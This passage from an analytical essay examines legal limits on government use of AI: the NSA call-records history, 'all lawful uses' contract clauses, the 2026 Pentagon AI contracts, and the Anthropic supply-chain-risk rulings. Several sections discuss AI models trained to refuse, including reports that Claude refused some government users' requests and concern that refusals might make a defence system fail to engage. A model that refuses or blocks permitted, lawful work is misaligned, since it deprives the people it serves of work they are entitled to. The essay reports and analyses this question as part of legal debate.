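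Congress could have decided the question itself, but it extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without changing the relevant words. The government later argued that Congress had approved the surveillance court's interpretation by doing so. Courts sometimes assume that legislators who re-enact a statute accept how judges have read it. That assumption makes little sense if most legislators and all voters don't know about the reading. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that examines counterterrorism programmes, objected that making this assumption here would undermine "the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

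In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the secret orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected the challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was intercepting their messages. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could use the leaked order to prove that the government had its records, which gave it standing to sue.

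In December 2013 a trial judge in Washington found the programme probably unconstitutional, but eleven days later a trial judge in New York ruled against the ACLU. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It also found that another statute prohibited phone companies from giving the government customer records except in listed circumstances, which, as the board recalled in a later report, "do not include Section 215 orders". If the board was right, a company that obeyed the surveillance court was helping to break that statute. The surveillance court had considered the conflict in 2008 and decided that its orders were valid, and the board could only recommend that the government stop the programme.

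On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The government conceded that most of the records had no direct relevance to terrorism, but argued that they might become useful "at some unknown time in the future", according to the court's account as quoted by the law firm Steptoe. On that reasoning almost any database would be relevant to some investigation. The Intercept (2015) reported that Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's interpretation "unprecedented and unwarranted".

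But the judges did not order the government to stop. Section 215 was about to expire on 1 June, and they left Congress time to act, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They also avoided the constitutional issue, since the statute was enough to decide the case.

The section lapsed as scheduled. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 but gave the NSA 180 days to switch to a narrower system. The agency asked the surveillance court to restart the programme for those months, and a judge agreed. He wrote that the appeals court's decision did not bind him and that he disagreed with it. In October the appeals court declined to halt the collection, because it thought Congress had meant to allow it during the transition. Lynch added that by passing the reform, Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance (quoted in emptywheel, 2015).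 Bulk collection ended on 29 November. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask for those connected to a specific phone number or similar identifier.

### What "all lawful uses" would have allowed

Suppose that in 2001 a developer had sold the NSA a model to analyse these records, under a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

| Period | What the government could cite | Could the NSA have used the model? |
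|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to May 2006 | The President's order and the Justice Department's advice | Yes, on the government's own reading |
| May 2006 to 2012 | Surveillance-court orders | Yes, with a court's secret approval |
| 2013 | The same orders, but two trial judges disagreed at the end of the year | Yes, though the use was now openly disputed |
| 2014 to 6 May 2015 | The same orders, against the oversight board's conclusion | Yes, because the board could only advise |
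| 7 to 31 May 2015 | A surveillance-court order that an appeals court had found unauthorised | Disputed, since no court had ordered a stop |
| June to 28 November 2015 | The transition period in the new statute, once the surveillance court had renewed its approval | Probably yes |
| From 29 November 2015 | A statute that bans bulk collection | No for new bulk records; yes for records of specific numbers |

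Most of these answers depend on what "lawful" means. When a court interprets a statute, it normally decides what the statute has meant all along. If "lawful" in a contract means what the law actually allowed, the NSA would have been in breach from the start under the appeals court's reading. A company that believed this in 2007 could not have proved it. If "lawful" means whatever the responsible officials or judges had approved at the time, the clause would have allowed the analysis for nearly all of those fourteen years.

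People deciding whether to run a search will prefer the second meaning because they can't wait for a ruling that may take years. But that meaning lets the government's lawyers decide what is legal whenever no court has ruled. Fixing the law at the date of signing would not have changed this. For example, a contract signed in 2007 would have fixed an interpretation that the developer wasn't allowed to read.

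A limit that named the activity, such as "no bulk analysis of Americans' call records", would have applied the same way every year. It would also have stopped the company from helping with a programme that judges were approving and that the government considered vital. In hindsight, the statute would have supported the company's refusal. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2006, and a developer that chose its limits this way would sometimes be wrong.

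### How providers have settled their doubts

American law already gives companies some ways to deal with a doubtful request without judging its legality alone.

The Wiretap Act provides for the certification that shields phone companies from customers' lawsuits. The Attorney General or another official the Act specifies must certify that the request is lawful without a warrant and that the government needs the company's help. The official must also describe the help and state how long it will last. The company is protected only while it stays within those terms.

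The certification procedure spares the company from guessing and makes a named official responsible. The Act requires more than the letters that phone companies received after 2001 provided. In 2004, after losing the Attorney General's approval, the government cited the approval of the President's counsel. The Act does not allow the counsel to certify, so a company that insisted on the statutory form would have had grounds to stop cooperating. Certification does little for the people under surveillance, though, because the official can be wrong and those people lose the right to sue the company.

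The Act also covers only help with intercepting communications. A developer whose model analyses purchased records cannot use the Act's procedure, but could put a similar one in its contract. The contract could, for example, require the Attorney General to certify in writing that a described use is lawful before the developer has to support it.

In November 2007 Yahoo received government directives to help with surveillance of people abroad. They were issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that Congress had passed that August. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government asked the surveillance court to enforce the directives, and in April 2008 the court did so.

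Yahoo appealed, but the surveillance court would not suspend the directives in the meantime. The government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day and doubling every week. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The review court accepted that Yahoo had standing to defend its customers' rights but found the surveillance reasonable.

Yahoo got a constitutional ruling about nine months after it received the directives, far sooner than most private plaintiffs do. But the court heard the case in secret, its customers didn't know anyone was arguing on their behalf, and the government kept Yahoo's name secret until 2013. Congress later gave providers the same right to challenge directives under Section 702. An AI developer that sells a model by contract normally receives no directive, so it has nothing to challenge in that court.

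In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple publicly refused, asked the judge to withdraw the order, and did not write the software while the case was pending. It argued that the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders supporting their decisions, did not let a judge force a company to weaken its own product.

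The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. It dropped the case a week later. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had accepted Apple's argument in a separate case, but no appeals court ruled on the argument.

The FBI had a warrant to search the San Bernardino phone and the consent of its owner, the attacker's employer, so nobody doubted that the search was legal. Apple disputed only whether a court could make it help. Its refusal is therefore a better precedent for a developer that refuses to build something than for one that doubts whether the customer's use is lawful. The case also shows that a government can overestimate how much it needs a company. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI technical unit had contacted its outside vendors only shortly before the government went to court, and that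 one of them had nearly finished a way to unlock the phone.

### Three default rules

An AI contract can deal with disagreement over whether a use is legal in at least three ways. The government's interpretation can prevail, so that the disputed use goes ahead unless a court stops it. The company's interpretation can prevail, so that the use stops unless a court allows it. Or the use can wait until a neutral party has ruled.

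A simple calculation helps to compare going ahead with waiting. Let *p* be the probability that a use is unlawful, *H* the harm if it goes ahead although it is unlawful, and *D* the cost of blocking it although it is lawful. Going ahead has an expected cost of *pH*, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Waiting is better if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*,

or equivalently if *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

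| Use | *p* | *H* | *D* | *pH* | (1 − *p*)*D* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling residents from bought location records, with no deadline | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | Wait |
| Searching the same records when officials expect an attack tonight | 0.4 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 30 | Go ahead |
| Defending a base automatically against incoming drones | 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 95 | Go ahead |
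| Sending a drone that picks human targets in a city | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 | Wait |

Waiting is better for the profiling programme whenever the chance that it is unlawful exceeds about 17 per cent, while for the base the chance would have to exceed 83 per cent. The two rows about location records involve the same data and the same legal doubt, but urgency reverses the result. Whether a decision is a data query or a battlefield decision therefore does not always determine whether waiting is better.

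The loss from waiting also grows with time. Suppose it is 0.05 units for each day without the profiling programme, so that *D* = 2 represents forty days. Waiting then stops being worthwhile after about 133 days. Yahoo's case took roughly twice that long, and the ACLU waited almost two years for the ruling on Section 215. A rule that delays uses until there is a ruling therefore needs a deadline for that ruling.

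The calculation assumes that the neutral decider always recognises an unlawful use. If the decider wrongly approves a share *e* of unlawful uses, waiting prevents only (1 − *e*)*pH* of the expected harm. Waiting would then be worthwhile for the profiling programme only if the decider caught more than 30 per cent of unlawful uses, and a court that hears only the government might not. On the appeals court's reading of Section 215, the surveillance court kept approving an unauthorised programme for nine years, so waiting for its orders would have delayed the programme without preventing it.

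The calculation leaves out any benefit from an unlawful use, on the assumption that officials have no right to that benefit. It also adds up harms to different people. *H* falls mostly on the people an agency profiles, while *D* falls on the agency and perhaps on the victims of an attack it failed to prevent. Neither party to the contract can be trusted to estimate these numbers alone. Government lawyers have reason to put *p* low and *D* high, as the FBI did when it claimed to need Apple's help. The oversight board found no case in which the bulk phone records programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, which suggests that *D* was small for that programme.

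If the government decides what the law means, the base can defend itself, but the profiling programme can run for years before a court reviews it, if one ever does. Letting the company decide stops the programme, but it leaves a legal issue that concerns the whole country to executives, who often have less information than the agency. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to private companies making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", Biddle reports. Her objection applies equally to companies that approve a use and those that block it.

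The default should therefore vary by use. A contract could require officials to get a ruling before starting a bulk data programme unless they certify an emergency, in which case they could proceed and seek approval afterwards. FISA already lets the Attorney General authorise emergency wiretaps this way. Soldiers should never have to wait for a ruling during an attack, so the parties could settle legal doubts about a weapon before the military fields it, when a month's delay does little harm. No one should deploy the city drone in the table before getting a ruling.

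The harder problem is finding someone neutral to decide. The surveillance court can rule on surveillance under FISA, but no existing court approves data purchases or autonomous weapons in advance. A contract would help a developer establish standing, because ordinary courts recognise a broken contractual promise as an injury. State secrets could still stop the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court found that it could not judge the companies' defence without exposing secrets, so it refused relief to both sides and left them where they had been when the suit began. If a dispute between a developer and the Pentagon ended the same way, the Pentagon would probably keep using the model.

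The parties could instead name an arbitrator with a security clearance, perhaps a retired judge. The arbitrator could decide whether the contract allowed a use but could not make an unlawful programme lawful. People outside the contract would still have no say in the decision. But the arbitrator could rule within weeks and would not work for either side.

### Who has the final word in the 2026 contracts?

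The wording OpenAI has published does not name a person or body to decide whether a use is lawful. Astral Codex Ten's list of questions that employees and journalists should ask the company includes who makes that decision and what OpenAI could do if it believed a use was unlawful and the Pentagon disagreed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a partial answer at a staff meeting in early March. He told employees that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He also said that Hegseth would have final operational control but that the Pentagon would let OpenAI build its own safety framework, according to Business Today (2026), which cites a CNBC report.

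These remarks are mostly about whether a military action is wise. Altman's examples were a strike on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela, and he told employees that they did not get to weigh in on whether such actions were good or bad. A company can give up any say over strategy and still insist on its own reading of the law. But Altman had also explained the deal by saying that Anthropic wanted "specific prohibitions in the contract, rather than citing applicable laws", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. If a contract cites applicable laws, someone has to interpret them, and the Pentagon will do so first.

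OpenAI's control of its filters may matter more than any clause about interpretation. If a filter blocks a search, the Pentagon cannot run it until it persuades OpenAI to allow it, so OpenAI's interpretation prevails in practice. The government's interpretation prevails if the filter misses the search or nobody has written a rule for it. OpenAI could also end the contract over a violation if it discovered one. According to The Intercept, the amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands. Those engineers might notice misuse, but the public does not know whether they would have authority to stop it.

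The parties may already disagree about the law. When asked whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national-security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept points out that the Pentagon has done so for years with its lawyers' approval. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently. The later clause on purchased data narrows this dispute but doesn't specify who would resolve future ones.

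OpenAI also announced that the Department planned a working group of its policy and operational staff, AI developers and cloud providers. OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue. The group could reveal disagreements earlier, but nothing OpenAI has published indicates that it would have the power to decide them.

Google appears to have kept less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source confirming that Google's agreement allows "all lawful use". The other known terms come from a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to veto the government's "lawful" operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm these terms.

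The agreement reportedly adds that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Pentagon would presumably decide what is appropriate. According to EFF, it had reportedly offered Anthropic a similar promise, to respect the company's limits "as appropriate". Alex Turner, who was then a Google DeepMind researcher and resigned in June, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October, said Google seemed to have little ability to monitor how the military used its models after delivery, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

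The contract documents that The Intercept obtained seem consistent with this, since OpenAI's amendment has a section called "System Oversight" and the released Google and xAI documents have no such section. But the government had not yet released the documents for Google's and xAI's classified deployments, where such a section would be most likely to appear.

Google's no-veto clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so, read literally, it does not stop Google from objecting to an unlawful one. But Google would have to show that the decision was unlawful, and none of the reported terms provides for anyone to hear its argument. By then, Google might already have complied with a Pentagon request to loosen the filter that would have blocked the use.

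## Did the courts treat the two limits differently in 2026?

Two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results. The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk, why the government had acted, and how much it mattered that Anthropic trains its own models. Neither court based its decision on a difference between the surveillance limit and the weapons limit, or on whether either limit repeated existing law.

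### Two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, as Lawfare explained. Both let officials exclude a supplier, but they define the danger differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
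| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national-security systems | An agency's information technology more broadly |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Normally before the exclusion, but afterwards if the agency finds an urgent national-security need |
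| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

A company notified of an exclusion under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

### The California judgment

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at contract terms that a supplier openly asks for. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it so publicly. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining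 stubbornly.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The Secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available but did not discuss any alternatives. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

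Anthropic's main constitutional claim was that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action even if Anthropic had not spoken.

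Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael cited the company's hostility in the press in his memorandum as a reason the risk had grown. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and it announced the punishment the day after Amodei published his statement.

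On 24 February, before that statement, Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses". This fits her account less well, because it suggests that signing would have prevented the designation. Lin relied instead on a later filing in which the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract said, so signing would not have removed that risk. She also noted that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the press was covering the dispute. The evidence probably supports both motives. If so, the burden of proof matters a great deal, because the government had to show that the contract dispute alone would have led to the same measures.

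Lin also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a national-security risk and barred it from federal work. Michael had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In a declaration of 17 March he repeated that the company was reasonably likely to do something of the kind, but by 24 March he had dropped the claim and was citing only the risk of model updates. If the Pentagon had consulted Anthropic before the designation, the company could have corrected this mistake.

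The judgment left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Judge Lin objected to the permanent ban across all federal agencies and to Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked authority to tell agencies what to stop using.

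### The appeals court's judgment

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit left the § 4713 designation in place in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

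In September the majority held that § 4713 doesn't require malicious intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on this reading, officials may ask whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit a function that the government considers operationally necessary. Because the supplier's reasons don't matter, a company that restricts its product out of conscience can be a supply-chain risk in the same sense as one that works for a foreign intelligence service.

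The wording partly supports this reading. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", and "maliciously" describes only one item on the list. But a supplier would normally hide sabotage or data extraction, so a judge could reasonably read "otherwise manipulate" as covering other hidden interference, not a restriction the supplier announces in its contract.

Katsas also rejected both constitutional claims. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy. He found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a chance to contest it.

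The two courts therefore disagreed more about the government's motive than about the First Amendment. Lin protected what Anthropic had said about its limits, but she did not hold that a company has a constitutional right to put limits in a government contract. If the government had acted only because Anthropic refused to sign, her main reason for finding retaliation would no longer apply.

Henderson had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on a Yale administrative-law blog. In her dissent, she argued that Congress had passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's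 demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report, quotes her as writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the opposite of her position and probably a slip.

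Henderson's warning is persuasive because the Pentagon had an easier way to protect itself, which was to end the contract. Amodei had even offered to help it change suppliers. A designation also stops other defence contractors from using the company's products in work for the Pentagon, which gives officials a powerful threat in any negotiation. The majority's best answer is that Claude was already inside contractors' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it from the Pentagon's systems. When Lin considered a similar argument under § 3252, she pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors.

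### Contract terms or trained refusals?

Both the California court and the D.C. Circuit described the limits as contractual, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic could also enforce them by training Claude to refuse.

Lin thought the Pentagon's testing of each new model before deployment largely dealt with that risk. The government offered no evidence that these tests, which use prompts resembling the model's intended uses, would miss a hidden restriction. It also did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found anything wrong.

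The majority in Washington was more worried about how Anthropic might train the model. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". He cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a delivered model, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

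Each court was partly right. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some requests, and a customer cannot test every situation that soldiers might meet. But the refusals are weak evidence that Anthropic would use training to enforce the two disputed limits. The refusals in the California record came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from Claude Gov. If the overseas operation was the one in Michael's memorandum, Amodei had already said that Anthropic did not object to it.

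The majority's test would also cover other suppliers. Every company that trains a model can train refusals into it, and the filters that OpenAI says it controls would give it a more direct power to interrupt than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, so it evidently doesn't consider every such power an unacceptable risk. Katsas could answer that Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the Pentagon about what the military should be allowed to do. But that would make the risk depend partly on the company's opinions, which is close to what Lin held unconstitutional.

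### Neither limit was judged separately

Lin recorded Anthropic's different reasons for the two limits, including a worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But her legal analysis treated both limits alike, as usage restrictions, and would have been the same if Anthropic had insisted on only one.

Lin did not examine whether either limit repeated the law. Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms restricted the military "beyond the limitations imposed by law" and that this made the company a supply-chain risk. Lin could reject the second claim without testing the first because, on her reading, an open demand is not sabotage, even if it goes far beyond the law.

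Katsas's example of a defence system that fails to engage fits the weapons limit much better than the surveillance limit. If Claude refuses to search a database, an analyst may lose time or a lead, but if it refuses to fire at an incoming missile, people may die within seconds. The majority could therefore have asked whether the surveillance limit alone would justify an exclusion. Its reported reasoning concerns whether Claude would work when the Pentagon needed it, whatever the reason for a refusal, so it does not depend on the answer to that question.

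The government's statements gave the courts a reason to consider the limits separately. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" and that the Department had no interest in it, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. If he was right, the surveillance limit barred only what the law already barred, and Michael's complaint about terms beyond the law could apply only to the weapons limit. To test Parnell's claim, a judge would have had to decide whether it covers purchased location records and other legally unsettled uses, which neither judgment does.

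The D.C. Circuit decided only that the Secretary had stayed within the 2018 act and the Constitution, which legally permits him to exclude Anthropic. Michael wrote after the ruling that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", but the decision doesn't establish that Anthropic acted undemocratically by refusing the Secretary's terms.

### What this means for a limit that only repeats the law

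Neither ruling gives special protection to a developer whose limit only repeats the law. On Lin's reading, the developer doesn't need any, because a term that a supplier states openly is not a supply-chain risk, whatever the term forbids. The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's reading matters more to other companies than Lin's, which other judges don't have to follow. Challenges to exclusions under § 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, and its later panels must follow the ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

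A limit that only repeats the law should be safer even under the D.C. Circuit's reading, as long as it stays in the contract. An agency can hardly call a function operationally necessary if the law forbids the agency to use it. The developer could also accept "all lawful uses", the term the Pentagon considered essential, without giving up anything. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over "lawful military uses". His objection doesn't apply to a supplier that bars only unlawful uses, because it keeps no such control on paper.

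Training the limit into the model removes much of this safety, because the model will sometimes refuse lawful requests by mistake. The majority was concerned that the Pentagon could not predict what Claude would do, and Anthropic's good intentions did not resolve that concern. A developer that trained its model to refuse only unlawful surveillance could face the same concern after a few mistaken refusals.

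Unclear law creates a similar problem for a limit that exists only in a contract. The majority's assessment of the risk included a disagreement over what Anthropic's contract allowed. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance is open to the same kind of disagreement, for example over whether the FBI needs a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702. A developer could reduce its exposure by disclosing every trained refusal before delivery and agreeing in advance how to settle disputes about the law. Neither court has ruled on whether that would be enough.

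### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. A majority of those judges must vote for a rehearing. If they do, the court would normally set aside the panel's judgment until the full court rules.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most requests for rehearing. Still, the split panel and the majority's broad reading give the full court a reason to take the case.

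In California, Lin granted a permanent injunction, and National Law Review reported in October that the case had seen no further action. The government had earlier appealed her temporary order from March. That appeal was on hold in August because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

The injunction stops the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's ban, so they may use Claude. It does not protect Anthropic from the § 4713 designation, and the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. National Law Review advises those contractors to treat the exclusion as binding unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

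## How could elected bodies settle the disputed limits?

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits went beyond the law. Congress could change whether they do by passing a statute, even if Anthropic's contracts stayed the same.

If Congress banned agencies from using AI to build files on Americans out of purchased records, a developer that already refused this work would be repeating the law, and nobody could say it was overriding Congress. If Congress voted to allow the practice, the refusal would go beyond the law and be harder to defend than it is today, because the company would be opposing a recorded vote.

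Many statutes allow something only on certain conditions, so a company's ban would repeat just part of such a law. If Congress allowed only autonomous weapons that passed certain tests, a company's ban on all autonomous weapons would repeat the law for those that failed, but it would also rule out weapons Congress had chosen to allow.

A statutory ban would also bind the Pentagon whichever supplier's model it used. Anthropic's limits apply only to Claude, so the Pentagon can avoid them by buying another model. A ban would automatically narrow every "all lawful uses" clause, because the banned use would no longer be lawful.

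### The Pentagon's order of 9 January

So far the executive branch has done more than Congress. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three coordinated memoranda that the Pentagon issued on 9 January. In the one on AI strategy, Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services within 180 days, according to the text quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. The deadline was 8 July.

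The order doesn't distinguish between a model that helps choose targets and one that drafts travel forms. Defense One (2026) interprets it to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force. The order doesn't repeal the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But in the same passage Hegseth told the Department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum, so officials who wanted to keep a stricter internal rule would have to explain why.

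In his memorandum of 5 June, President Trump supports the order by threatening uncooperative companies, including subcontractors, with the loss of their contracts. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the President's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

The June memorandum also sets a usage limit of the government's own, forbidding national-security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This only repeats existing rules. Small Wars Journal calls the memorandum's civil-liberties language strong but finds no dedicated oversight mechanism to support it. A later President could revoke the memorandum as easily as Trump revoked the Biden memorandum it replaced.

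### A draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies use, published a similar clause on 6 March. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause in AI contracts. The main term, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), was an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract.

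The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that it would displace vendors' safety policies. On that reading, a developer's published usage policy would not have applied where it forbade a lawful use.

Even developers that never dealt with the government could have been affected. The draft covered the AI a contractor used in its work as well as the AI it sold, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the clause, even though it had accepted the supplier's terms by clicking a box and could not negotiate them.

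GSA replaced the draft on 17 June with a narrower clause about protecting government data in language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version retreats from the sweeping licence and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The irrevocable licence that Allison-Hope and Levine described therefore comes from the earlier draft. The new clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins advised contractors about it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

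### Is a procurement clause a democratic decision?

A procurement clause has more public authority than a company's policy. Voters elected the President who appointed Hegseth, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress gave his department its power to buy things. Congress can also override any clause he writes.

But Congress did not vote on either clause, and neither clause establishes whether a particular use is a good idea. However many contracts include "any lawful use", that doesn't mean legislators have considered AI profiling. The clause prevents the supplier from choosing among lawful uses. A buyer is entitled to set that condition on its own purchases, so the Pentagon has a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but the clause is weak evidence that the public has approved the uses Anthropic refused.

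The two clauses also gave outsiders different chances to object. Hegseth sent his order directly to officials, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign and lose the work. GSA asked for comments, but through its process for updating standing contracts rather than formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA extended the first comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April. In the second round, it held a session for companies, trade associations, academics and individual practitioners, according to Alston & Bird.

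The licence shrank between the two drafts, and the comments may well be the reason. But most of the people GSA invited sell AI, advise companies that sell it, or study it. Someone whose shopping records an agency analyses is not a party to the contract and will probably never hear of the clause. The main reason to prefer a statute is that members of Congress represent that person.

### What Congress has enacted

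The defence authorisation act for 2026, an annual law that sets military policy, increased Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons. Lawfare says Section 1061 of the act gives legislators some insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track, among other things, the lawfulness of the AI systems it uses. These provisions give officials and legislators more information, but neither forbids a weapon or a kind of surveillance, so Anthropic's limits still go beyond what they require.

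Congress has not restricted purchases of personal data either. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The bills of 2026

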